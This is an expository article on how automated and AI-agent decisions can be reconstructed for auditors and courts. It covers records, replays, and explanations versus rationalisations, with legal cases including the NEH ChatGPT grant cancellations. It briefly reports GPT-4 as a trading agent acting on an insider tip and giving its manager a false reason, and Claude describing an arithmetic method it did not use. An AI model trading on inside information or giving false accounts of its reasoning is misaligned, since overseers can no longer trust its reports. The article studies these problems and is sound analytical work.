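# Reconstructing automated decisions for review: material equivalence and exact reproduction

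## What it means to reconstruct an automated decision

Banks, insurers, employers and public bodies leave many decisions wholly or partly to software. When someone challenges such a decision, the organisation has to show how it was made, often months later and after the software has changed. A reconstruction is an account of a decision built afterwards from records, from running the system again, or from both.

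*DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a purchasing system that both return APPROVE. In the regular run, a software agent retrieves a current alert about the supplier, applies the valid purchasing policy, receives a successful response from the budget system and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the irregular run, the alert is stale, the budget check times out, and an informal override leads to the same label.

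The two runs are equivalent for a clerk who only needs to know whether to expect a delivery, but not for an auditor who has to know whether the company committed its money properly. If the auditor asks about the irregular run and the company responds by running the request again under good conditions, the outputs match, but the new run doesn't show the stale alert, the failed check or the override. Each of these omissions is a material difference, meaning a difference between the original and its reconstruction that could change the answer to the question the reviewer has to decide. The reviewer is whoever judges the decision afterwards, here an auditor and in other cases a court, a supervisor or the person affected.

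### The parts of an automated decision

The simplest automated decisions come from fixed scoring models. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, built one from a data set of real credit applications. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that weighs five facts about each applicant and returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for applicants it rates as worse risks. Using fixed thresholds, the system approves applications that score below 0.45, refers those from 0.45 up to 0.55, and denies those at 0.55 or above. Anyone who has the inputs, the right version of the formula and the thresholds can work out the result with a calculator.

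Even here, the arithmetic is only part of what happened. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat an automated decision as a process involving both people and technology, from the commissioning of the system to the decision's effects. Problems often start outside the model, for instance in the purpose it is used for or in data that staff entered by hand. Human approval is also part of the process. Pang and colleagues distinguish the system's recommendation from the commitment, the act that puts the recommendation into effect. A person may perform that act, or a machine may do so under authority granted in advance. Storing APPROVE in a single field merges the two, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone with authority agreed.

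A language-model agent has more parts. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. An agent is such a model running inside software that lets it call tools (a credit database, a budget system, a news feed), carry information from one step to the next and revise its plan as it goes. Several agents may work in sequence, each receiving the previous one's output. The arrangement of the agents then becomes part of how the decision is made, even though no policy document mentions it. Han gave 32 constructed finance cases to a single agent and to a chain of ten, using the same small model with random variation set to zero. Each arrangement gave the same verdicts every time, but the two agreed on only 16 cases.

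According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supervisors of conventional trading systems assume that the logic of a decision is written down, that the system's state is the firm's own book, which the firm reconciles every day, and that an approved version does the same thing with the same inputs until somebody makes a controlled change. Agents break all of these assumptions. They give their logic as a free-text rationale that may be wrong, keep memories of their own, and can answer differently on identical inputs. The vendor may also update the model while the firm changes nothing.

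Memory is the least familiar of these, and Ren and colleagues illustrate it with an invented share trade. On Day 1, a falsified headline about the chip maker NVIDIA reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5. A reviewer who examined only the Day 5 news would miss the cause of that day's order. To find it, the reviewer needs a trace, which is the recorded sequence of steps that led to the decision, such as inputs, tool calls, intermediate outputs and approvals.

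### Reading the record

"Reproducing" or "explaining" a decision can mean reading what somebody wrote down at the time, running the old system again, running today's system, or writing an explanation afterwards. These activities produce different kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from offering one kind when the reviewer needs another.

A decision record is what a person or program wrote down about a decision when it happened. It can preserve facts that no new run will regenerate, such as the approving manager's name, the time of the approval and the authority behind it. But the record may be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data. The paper classes such an action as covered but not recoverable, because a reader can tell that the agent looked something up but not what it found.

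A fuller record can still mislead. In the experiments behind *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the software that ran the agents searched each answer for one of the permitted decisions. When it found none, it filled in a default label, which was "investigate" in the compliance task. The stored records do not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model produced, so a reader could easily mistake a failure to answer for a cautious judgment.

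A record has fidelity if its statements are true of the decision. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that nobody can establish fidelity from the record alone, because a false record can have exactly the same form as a true one. A reviewer also needs either the items the record cites or a second record from a party the decision-maker does not control. In the invented NVIDIA trade, the broker's statement is such a second record. The agent's book shows 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800 because only 800 of the last 1,000 went through.

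### Running the old system, and running today's

A replay means running a decision system again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the retained record. The term doesn't specify which version of the system to run, and that choice can change the decision, as it did in Han's credit experiment. Han trained a scoring model on 5,808 applications, then trained a refreshed version on 7,745 without changing the code or thresholds. For case 2270, the old version returned a score of 0.5580 and the refreshed version 0.5488. The threshold between referral and denial was 0.55, so the old version denied the application and the refreshed version referred it.

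Han had kept the old version, so the denial could be recovered and its reasons tested. Han changed a single factor in the application in each of three tests. Each time, the score fell below 0.55 and the denial became a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. These results are strong evidence about how the model handled its inputs, but no evidence that the inputs were true of the applicant. Similarly, replaying the purchasing system could not show who issued the informal override unless somebody had recorded it.

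When replaying an agent's decision, whoever runs the replay must also decide how to handle the agent's tool calls. Pang and colleagues distinguish several options. Reusing the original budget response tests whether the rest of the system follows the same course. Querying a read-only copy of the budget system tests how the agent behaves with the budget data now in that copy. A stand-in that always returns a timeout tests how the agent handles a failure, without placing a real order. A reviewer who sees only the final label cannot know which test was run. If the replay's result differs from the original, the difference is hard to interpret because, as Ren and colleagues point out, it may come from random variation in the model's output, a changed model version or a changed input.

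Running today's system shows what the organisation would decide now. Current reproducibility means that today's system gives the same answer each time it runs on the same case. Historical reproducibility means that a replay today recovers the decision that was actually made. The refreshed credit model returned a referral for case 2270 in all ten runs, so its answer was currently reproducible, but it did not match the original decision for that applicant.

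Such cases were rare. Of the 1,937 applications that Han had set aside for testing, 23 changed outcome under the refreshed model, so the new model would usually have indicated the old outcome correctly. But someone with only the new model, and no record of the old outcomes, could not tell which 23 had changed. Even an accurate explanation of why the new model refers case 2270 would not explain the denial that the applicant received.

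### Explanations and rationalisations

An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. It can rest on evidence from the decision itself, as in Han's tests on the preserved model. A rationalisation is a reason that a person or program produces to fit an action that is already known. *Recon* (2026) gives the example of a person who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, but only the second explains why the person did not ask for water. Many reasons will fit almost any action, so a good fit is weak evidence that a particular reason led to it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) classes most current tools for explaining machine-learning systems as rationalisations, to varying degrees, and warns that such explanations may have limited relevance to the underlying decision or fault.

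Language models make the problem worse because they write fluent reasons on request. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines the internal computations of the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Claude correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how it had reached that answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

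An agent's stated reasons can also be false when the stakes are higher. Ren and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure, received an insider tip. In most runs it traded on the tip, and it usually gave its manager some other reason. An audit that relied on the agent's report would have accepted a false account, so Ren and colleagues treat a rationale as a claim to test.

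Stated reasons can partly pass such a test. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among candidate answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile, and to say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. A second group showed no reliable effect. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were about something the profile already contained. Training may make stated reasons more accurate. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports a method that rewards models for naming the factors that influenced their answers and omitting the rest. The correlation between the real influences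 and the stated ones reached 0.664 at best, which is too weak for a stated reason to count as proof in an individual case.

A record written long after the decision may be accurate, but, as Brandes observes, a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation, and courts have their own rules against reasons given late. Brandes also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. The purchasing company may have excellent grounds for buying from that supplier, and those grounds could make the purchase acceptable, but they would not explain how the irregular run ended in an approval.

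A reconstruction may include an explanation, but it must state a specific course of events that someone else can check against records, a replay or both. It does not have to show that the decision was right. An accurate reconstruction of a wrongful refusal is successful because it allows the reviewer to find the error.

### The same in which respects?

Exact reproduction is the strictest standard for a replay. It requires the output and recorded steps to be identical to the original, character for character or bit for bit. A computer can check this without human judgment. But a replay would fail if the agent consulted the budget system before the supplier alert instead of after it, or if it worded an intermediate note differently. Pang and colleagues count a change in the order of independent lookups as benign as long as the result is still based on the same required evidence, applicable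 policies and line of authority.

A reconstruction is materially equivalent to the original decision process when there is no material difference between them. This standard is looser than exact reproduction, since a reconstruction can meet it even if a note is worded differently. It is also more demanding in some ways, because matching output is not always enough. An auditor of spending authority, at least, would not accept a regular run as a reconstruction of an irregular one, even though both produced the same output.

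A tolerance is the largest numerical difference that a comparison treats as no difference. The two scores for case 2270 differ by 0.0092, so a comparison with a seemingly strict tolerance of 0.01 would treat them as equal and miss the change from denial to referral. For an applicant with a score of 0.70, a shift of the same size would not change the denial.

Whether a difference matters therefore depends on who is asking and what they want to know. An evidentiary standard is what a reviewer requires before accepting that the decision was made as claimed. Han treats the adequacy of evidence as relative to the person verifying it, so a trace that satisfies a bank examiner may not satisfy the applicant whom the bank turned down. Cobbe and colleagues likewise expect a regulator checking compliance with financial rules to need different information than a firm checking its own policies does, and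 a court assigning liability to need different information than the person the decision concerned does.

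## What reviewers and courts ask a reconstruction to show

Suppose a bank had used Han's two scoring models, and the applicant in case 2270 complained about the denial. The applicant would want to know what had counted against the application. A banking supervisor would care more about whether the bank had proper control over its models. If the lender were a public agency, a court could also ask for the agency's grounds for refusal.

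### The grounds a public agency relied on

An American court reviewing a federal agency's decision looks at the grounds the agency relied on when it decided. The rule goes back to *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a company in reorganisation had bought some of its preferred shares while the plans were before the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. It based the refusal on duties to the company that it understood earlier court decisions to impose on managers. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently, and it would not uphold the order on another ground that the Commission could have used but hadn't. Brandes quotes the central sentence, which limits review to the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

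The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time for reasons drawn from its own experience with reorganisations. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. The two orders had the same effect on the managers, but the reasons for the second were not evidence of why the Commission had issued the first. Similarly, an agency that reruns a refusal on an improved system and gets another refusal may have a good basis for a new decision, but it has not defended the original one.

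The rule still allows explanation after a decision. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had rejected a proposed new bank in a brief letter. A lower court wanted to hear the whole matter afresh. The Supreme Court told it to concentrate on "the administrative record already in existence" and, if the letter explained too little, to get the Comptroller to explain further by affidavit or testimony. An administrative record in this sense is the material the agency had before it, which is broader than a decision record.

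In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an agency may elaborate on the reason it originally gave for a decision but may not supply new ones unless it makes a new decision. The department had ended a programme that shielded from deportation people who had come to the United States as children. Nine months later, with the dispute already in court, a new secretary issued a memorandum with further reasons. According to Brandes, the Court defended the rule partly as a matter of accountability and partly because litigants and judges would otherwise have to deal with reasons that kept changing.

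None of these cases involved software, so applying them to it takes some care. If an agency has kept the model it used and later finds that the refusal depended on one input, as Han did with case 2270, the finding describes the original decision. That looks like elaboration, at least if the agency relied on the model's score from the start. An explanation of the current model's output looks like a new reason. A language model's answer when asked months later why it refused is harder to classify. It may repeat the original ground, but the agency would need evidence from the time of the decision to show this.

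### Reasons without the source code

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights require EU institutions to state their reasons in the decision itself. Brandes notes that the Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. An institution can therefore lose a case because of how it explained a decision, even if it was entitled to make that decision.

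In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) work with authors from other legal systems through a hypothetical case in which a Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the local authority refuses the licence as contrary to the public interest, without explaining further or letting her see the program.

Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law in Zußner and Wang, finds the authority's reasons plainly inadequate. Reasons need not cover every detail of fact and law, but they must do more than refer to a program's unintelligible opinion. Parona also expects the Court of Justice to reject reasons that the authority supplies later, especially once a case has begun, because people need them beforehand to judge whether a challenge is worth bringing.

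Matthias Zußner reaches the same result under Austrian law. Ms Tramp must be able to understand which factors led to the refusal. The authority can explain them without the source code, which doesn't have to be in the case file. If the authority omits its reasons, it cannot supply them later in court. The Austrian court, however, has to decide for itself whether she should have the licence and give its own reasons, rather than simply send the matter back. From then on, how the program produced its assessment matters much less.

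Source code would be a poor substitute for reasons. The code of Han's scoring program alone would not include the weights, which come from training, or the applicant's data. French law gives people access to the code of algorithms that public bodies use for decisions, as Maximilien Lanna explains in the same collection, but it also obliges the authority to describe the main features of the processing on request. Defendants in criminal trials, by contrast, tend to want source code so they can look for faults in the machine that produced the evidence.

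In China, according to Xixin Wang, the authority would have to show which variables the program considered, whether the law allows them and in what respect Ms Tramp fell short. It might be able to keep the code secret, but it would have to disclose the factors and explain in general terms how the program works. Chinese evidence rules are stricter than the rule in *Camp v. Pitts*. An authority cannot use evidence it gathered after acting to show that the act was lawful, and if no human took part in the original decision, a justification that a person wrote later would be inadmissible.

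Katrin Nyman-Metcalf describes an Estonian case in which people complained that the state had processed forestry notifications automatically when it should have used the full procedure. In 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court found that a person had entered the data and that the software only checked notifications against the rules, passing problem cases to an official. The complainants would have won if they had shown a case that the software should have passed to an official but didn't. The routing of their cases was therefore what a reconstruction had to get right.

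### What the person affected can demand

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer invoked the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result.

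The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

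Exact reproduction does little to meet this standard. A bank could rerun the old model on case 2270, reproduce the original score exactly, send the applicant the complete calculation and still fail. Han's tests, which each change one factor, are much closer to what the Court had in mind, but they would have to be run on the old model. The refreshed model refers the unchanged application, so a test on it would suggest that the applicant had nothing to change.

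Explanations of this kind can get complicated because, for an applicant with a score of 0.70, there may be no single change that would have helped, and the bank would then have to choose among combinations of changes. The applicant is often the best person to check whether the data were true. The Court linked the right to an explanation to the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make with a system's help. People significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems can demand an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An accurate account of the model alone is therefore not enough. If a loan officer had decided case 2270 after looking at the score, the bank would have to explain what part the score played.

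Whether Article 86 applies depends on how the Act classifies the system. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but Parona doubts that the program in the kiosk case would qualify. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Courts may take some time to settle how much detail Article 86 requires.

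American lenders work under an older and more concrete rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a denial, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal ones. A lender can't only tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender must disclose a principal factor even if the applicant would not see its connection with creditworthiness. But the lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

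More than one set of principal reasons can be correct, because the commentary accepts several ways of picking them. A bank can, for example, compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. Suppose more points are better, and an applicant gets 10 points for length of credit history and 20 for unused credit. If the averages for all applicants are 25 and 30, credit history has the larger shortfall, at 15 points against 10. If the averages for those who only just passed are 16 and 28, unused credit has the larger shortfall, at 8 points against 6. A bank that wants to reconstruct the notice it sent, as well as the score, therefore has to know which method it used.

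### What a bank supervisor looks for

Bank supervisors mostly ask about the model and the bank's control over it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It told banks to have informed, independent people challenge their models by checking whether the design was sound, whether the model continued to work as intended, and how its outputs compared with what later happened. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits.

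Han reads model-risk guidance as requiring a bank to show how it produced a particular decision. The 2011 text is less direct. A bank could satisfy most of it by documenting and testing a model thoroughly, and still be unable to tell an applicant why it had refused the loan. In Han's experiment, the refreshed model changed about 1.2 percent of the outcomes. A supervisor might find that acceptable if the bank had tested and approved the new version, but the applicant in case 2270 could not learn from the overall rate how the bank decided their case. A supervisor would also need individual files to investigate a complaint or suspected unequal treatment.

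The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised the guidance in 2026. The new version, SR 26-2, reportedly excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, it is a weak basis for deciding what evidence a bank must keep of an agent's decisions, although Han cites it as one sign that regulators increasingly expect decisions to remain auditable. Banks' other duties would still apply. For example, Regulation B requires a lender to give rejected credit applicants specific reasons, even when an agent makes the decision.

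### Reconstructing the ChatGPT grants decisions

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. Grant holders and scholarly associations sued, and in May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in New York ruled in their favour. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) held that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that the officials who made them had no authority to do so. It did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts ordinarily review agency decisions. The government appealed in July 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*).

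The NEH's staff first rated the grants for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration opposed. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body the president had set up to cut spending. For each grant that the staff had marked as not applicable, Fox gave ChatGPT a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with Yes or No and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

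ChatGPT answered Yes for a museum exhibition on whaling, an edition of ancient Roman laws and a project to digitise old Boston Pops concerts. Fox copied its explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the final list. By McMahon's count, the government labelled 1,057 grants as DEI in this way and cancelled them for that reason alone.

DOGE staff wrote the official letters to grant holders, typed in the signature of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, and sent them. In one version, they wrote that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He had asked Fox to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, while conceding that "it's your decision", but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Anyone who had only the letter would have been wrong about who made the decision and would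 not have known about the DEI label.

The government's first administrative record, 27 documents all from the NEH, had the same gaps. It did not show how anyone had chosen the grants, who had applied the criteria or what information that person had looked at, and it contained no trace of DOGE's keyword searches or of ChatGPT. The Clearinghouse also lists the review's main tool, a shared spreadsheet, as missing. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record, which has to include everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly.

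Four days later, McMahon's *Order* (2025) found that the government had not reviewed in good faith the files of everyone involved. The government now had to search properly and make four officials available for questioning by the end of January, under deadlines given in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026). It then produced about 3,700 more documents, along with the prompts and the spreadsheets. The law firm Sidley's commentary on the case, *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, advises companies to assume from the outset that opponents in a lawsuit may obtain such material.

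The officials had used Signal, a messaging app, with automatic deletion, and some of the plaintiffs asked the court to penalise the government for the lost messages. McMahon refused because the plaintiffs had not proved that anyone meant to keep the messages from them, and they had won without them, using emails, spreadsheets and testimony. It helped that the government largely conceded that it had picked grants for their perceived connection with DEI. If the government had denied this, the lost messages could have mattered more.

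McMahon weighed later testimony by its value as evidence of the original decision. Fox agreed under oath that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans during Reconstruction counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". His testimony was consistent with the spreadsheets. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but his own email contradicted him, and he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. The government's lawyers attributed any objectionable sorting to ChatGPT. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government could not name a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

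Running the same prompts again would have added very little. Reproducing every answer word for word with the same version of ChatGPT would have confirmed that the stored answers were genuine, which the government already admitted for the examples in dispute. It would not have shown who overruled McDonald or who sent the letters. A new answer of No for the whaling exhibition would have changed nothing either, because McMahon held that a label's accuracy did not matter. The government had acted on the label the grant carried at the time.

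New runs could have helped explain why ChatGPT answered Yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and No for a project with veterans in West Texas. McMahon attributed the difference to race, but the descriptions also differed in other ways, since the Texas project was about reading war literature. Running the first description again without the words "Chinese American" would test whether those words affected the answer. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what answers Fox wanted and supplied them. New runs could test that too, with the right version of the program and a record of how Fox had entered the prompts. The judgment did not depend on the results, because the government had adopted the answers regardless of what had produced them.

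### Han's verifiability gap

Han has put the dependence on the reviewer into a formula. Each review of a decision *d* has a context *q* with three parameters: the verifier, the evidentiary standard σ, and the time that has passed since the decision. The "verifiability gap" is then

G(d, q) = max{0, ρ(A, σ) − V(d, q)}

Here A is the authority the organisation delegated to the system, ρ(A, σ) is the verification the standard requires for that much authority, and V is the verification available. V depends on how well the organisation can explain the decision and how well it can reproduce it. The standard determines whether the reviewer needs an explanation, a reproduction, or both. The requirement rises as a system moves from assisting people to recommending, then to acting with approval, and then to acting on its own.

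In an invented example, a standard requires 5 units of verification. If the bank can offer 3, the gap is 2. If it can offer 8, the gap is 0 rather than −3, so extra evidence about one decision cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

The notation defines each gap for one decision and one review, which makes it hard to call a model simply verifiable or unverifiable. Han also separates the gap from whether the decision was accurate or fair, since a sound decision can have a large gap and a discriminatory decision can have almost none. The grants decisions came close to the second case after the government produced its documents.

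But the formula has no units, and the subtraction assumes that the requirement and the evidence are measured on the same scale. In the grants case, the problem with the first 27 documents was their content, not their number. A different 27 that included the prompt, the emails to McDonald and the final list might have given the court most of what it needed.

The formula also oversimplifies the effect of time. Han is mainly concerned with evidence that decays, for instance because a provider changes its model. In the grants case, the evidence before the court grew, because the government had kept the spreadsheets all along and the court had to force it to hand them over. Han defines V as the capacity for verification that an organisation has retained, but labels it in the formula as the verification available. For several months of the grants case, the government retained much more of that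 capacity than was available to the court.

The authority A may be the hardest quantity to determine in advance. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which would put the program at Han's lower levels, where it assists or recommends. McMahon found that the answers went into the cancellation list without meaningful review. Only the reconstruction showed how much authority the program had in practice, and therefore how much evidence its use required.

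## When a party asks to re-test the machine's result

In the grants case, nobody had to find out whether ChatGPT's answers were right, because the government had acted on them either way. In other cases, the parties dispute only whether the result is accurate. A driver fined by a court because a camera measured 92 km/h knows the reason for the fine but cannot contest it without a way to check the measurement. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes the same point about a person with a risk score of 0.73, who may understand the decision but still be unable to verify the score, try other inputs or produce evidence against it.

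### Speed cameras that keep no raw data

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023), Germany's federal constitutional court, describes a simplified procedure that German courts use in speeding cases. They treat a reading from a camera type approved by the national metrology institute as a "standardised measurement", made under rules so strict that the same conditions should give the same result. If the police used a calibrated camera according to its manual, the judge normally has to state only the method, the speed and the margin subtracted for measuring error. The judge checks the camera itself only if the driver offers concrete signs of a fault, and a general claim that the reading is wrong is not enough.

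The shortcut spares local courts from examining the same technology in every small case. But concrete signs of a fault are most likely to be in the camera's data, which the driver doesn't have.

In 2016 a Traffistar S350 laser camera in Saarland recorded a driver at 27 km/h over the limit. The driver's lawyer asked for the raw data (the sensor readings from which the camera calculates a speed), but the camera had deleted them. On 5 July 2019 Saarland's constitutional court quashed the €100 fine (Lv 7/17). As the Bundesverfassungsgericht later summarised the judgment, the right to an effective defence can require the storage of raw data if the driver has no other reliable means of defence, storage is technically possible, and the data are suitable for verifying the measurement. The Saarland court considered all three conditions met. Drivers elsewhere, including one before the constitutional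 court of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW), have cited the judgment for a simpler rule, that a reading without raw data is unusable.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht decided a related case on 12 November 2020 (2 BvR 1616/18). Two lower courts had refused to help a driver get information that was not in the case file. According to the law firm Caspers Mock, the Bundesverfassungsgericht set aside both rulings and sent the case back. It accepted the shortcut itself, but held that if drivers have to produce concrete signs of a fault, fairness requires that they can see relevant information the authority holds, even outside the file. They must name the information specifically, and it must be connected with the charge and recognisably relevant to the defence. The authority or the trial court decides in each case whether a request qualifies.

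The 2020 ruling helps when data exist but an authority withholds them. In one case that reached the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW, an expert could not confirm a reading of 55 km/h within the permitted error because nobody would release the raw data. The AG Würzburg (2022), a local court, relied on the ruling when a driver asked for the data from a whole measurement series and the password and token needed to open them. The ruling helps much less when the camera never stored the data. The Verfassungsgericht Brandenburg describes an expert who received the case file, the password and the token but still had no raw data to check the speed against.

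On 20 June 2023 the Bundesverfassungsgericht considered a case involving a camera of that kind (2 BvR 1167/20). A Leivtec XV3 had measured a driver at 22 km/h over the limit, after the deduction for error, and a local court had imposed a fine of €105. The higher regional court in Braunschweig let the fine stand and said that no rule, constitutional or otherwise, required anyone to record raw data so that a measurement could be reconstructed later. The driver argued that a right to inspect data is useless if the authorities can choose cameras that delete the data.

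The Bundesverfassungsgericht left that question open and declined to hear the complaint because the driver had not argued it well enough. The driver wanted more than access to existing information but had not shown why the right to a fair trial should oblige the state to keep or create possible evidence. The judges noted that the higher regional courts almost unanimously reject such a duty, and named Saarland as the exception. Later in 2023 the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW followed the same reasoning. In 2025 it dismissed as inadmissible a complaint about an €80 fine based on a reading from a Traffistar S350, the same type of camera as in the Saarland case (Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW).

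German drivers therefore have a right to see relevant evidence that exists, but outside Saarland they have no established right to have it stored in the first place. This gives authorities and manufacturers a reason to store less. The driver in the 2023 case said that the Leivtec software had saved many individual readings until an update stopped this. The judges doubted that the driver had substantiated this claim. They also saw no sign that the state had arbitrarily obstructed the defence, which suggests that they might treat deliberate obstruction differently.

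The federal prosecutor and the driver's lawyer disagreed about how much raw data would help. The prosecutor told the court that experts do not agree on what the term means, and that other checks, such as calculating the speed from the camera's photographs, work at least as well. The lawyer replied that later tests had found errors in the Leivtec XV3, and that raw data would have exposed them sooner. If so, the example gives both sides some support, because official approval had not guaranteed correct readings, but experts found the fault by testing the equipment, without using any one driver's stored data.

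### Source code for a DNA program

TrueAllele, a program from Cybergenetics, analyses samples that contain DNA from several people. It returns a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by their probability if the suspect did not. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed. Nobody can check an individual ratio against the truth the way one could check a speed with a second camera, because the sample either contains the suspect's DNA or it doesn't.

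Defendants have therefore asked for the source code. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) compares two courts that ruled differently on such requests. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court overturned an order to disclose the code. The court reasoned that the defence's own expert had shown she understood the method, and that anyone could read about it in patents and published articles. It also thought that existing validation studies, which had tested the program's performance, were enough for the defence to assess its reliability.

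In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. The court pointed out that articles about a method do not show that the program implements it correctly. Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. The version used in the case was also newer than every study the prosecution cited. Cybergenetics had offered to show the code to an expert at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would face an automatic $1 million liability. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

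Both courts applied versions of the *Frye* test, which asks whether scientists in the field generally accept a method. The New Jersey court also had an example of what a code review can find. In 2016 a federal court had ordered disclosure of the code of FST, another DNA program, to a defendant who had no such example to cite. An audit then showed that FST silently left some genetic locations out of its calculation, which neither the documentation nor any validation study had revealed. *Pickett* established only that the defence should be able to look for a similar fault in TrueAllele, not that one existed.

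Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed disclosure of TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order it in 21 of them. They conclude that the choice of test for scientific evidence makes little difference, because refusals were common under several tests. They have little evidence for this outside the *Frye* states, and the only federal case, which used the more demanding *Daubert* test, ended in disclosure. The refusals were also not independent judgments about the program. The *Pickett* court objected that earlier courts had relied on one another and on the same studies by the developer.

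### The teachers who could not replicate their scores

The Houston school district used a statistical program called EVAAS to score its teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS, which made the program, kept the code secret even from the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert examined the code under a protective order but still could not replicate the scores.

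This was because EVAAS estimated all teachers' scores together and measured them against a statewide average, so each score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils. Recalculating a single score required the past test results of that teacher's pupils and the data of teachers across the district and the state. The district admitted that to correct an error in one score it would have to rerun the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. The judge called this a "house-of-cards fragility". Han's credit model, by contrast, scores each applicant separately.

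The district argued that the teachers had received a general description of the method. The judge found that this was no substitute for being able to verify a particular score. The judge let the claim of unfair procedure go forward but dismissed the claims that the scoring was irrational or unequal, and so did not rule that the scores were wrong. Nor did the judge order SAS to publish its code. The judge wrote that if a public employer makes such serious decisions with a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of EVAAS scores as long as nobody could verify them.

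The teachers thus won without a successful reconstruction. Saarland's constitutional court had taken a similar approach in its camera case, barring the authorities from using a result that the driver could not check.

### When the evidence no longer exists

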